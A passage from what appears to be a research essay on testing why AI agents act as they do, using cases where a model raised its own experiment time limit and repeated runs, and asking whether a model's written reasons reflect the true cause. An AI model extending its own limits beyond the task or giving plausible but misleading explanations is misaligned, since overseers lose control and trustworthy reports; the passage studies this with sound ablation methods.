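Removing the mention of time lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0.05. This difference of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the request lowers the rate by only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.16, so the request may have no effect or a fairly large one. Reducing that standard error to 0.05 would take about 200 runs of each version.

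In this example, the scaffold's report triggered the edit, and the first model readily treated the time limit as something it could change. The second model rarely did so after reading the same report. The edit therefore depended on an interaction between the report and the model. The first model also stopped raising the limit when it learned that the limit was fixed, which is evidence against a strong drive to gain time.

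The repetitions with new seeds need a different test because there is no instruction to delete. The experimenter can swap in another model at that point in the run, or remove earlier passages in which the model planned to repeat its experiments. If the model still repeats them in several scaffolds with different prompts, a trained disposition becomes the more likely explanation.

Existing transcripts do not always allow such tests. Bansal and Balaji ran the leading models at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's choice of words, so reruns at that setting would mostly repeat the same answer. Their transcripts also include only the first 3,000 characters of each raw response, which may not be enough to restore the exact context. Kirgis and colleagues released detailed logs for only one of their two projects because the other paper was still unpublished. Each rerun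 of a project several days old might also need hours of computing before it reached the step in question.

### The model's stated reasons

Transcripts often contain the model's explanation of what it is doing, but this explanation may not give the actual cause. In the AI Scientist case, the explanation fits ordinary repair, since it mentions the time-out and nothing about resources. However, a model may have learned to write a plausible reason before an edit it would have made anyway, and it may leave out whatever actually influenced it.

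The same kind of deletion can test whether a written explanation affects the model's action. Suppose the model in the invented example wrote that the network needed more time to learn, and then raised the limit. The experimenter can remove that sentence, or replace it with one about the experiment being too large, and let the model continue. If it still raises the limit in about 12 of 20 runs, the explanation made little difference. If it shrinks the experiment instead, the written reason affected the action. Even then, the test would not show why the model wrote that reason.
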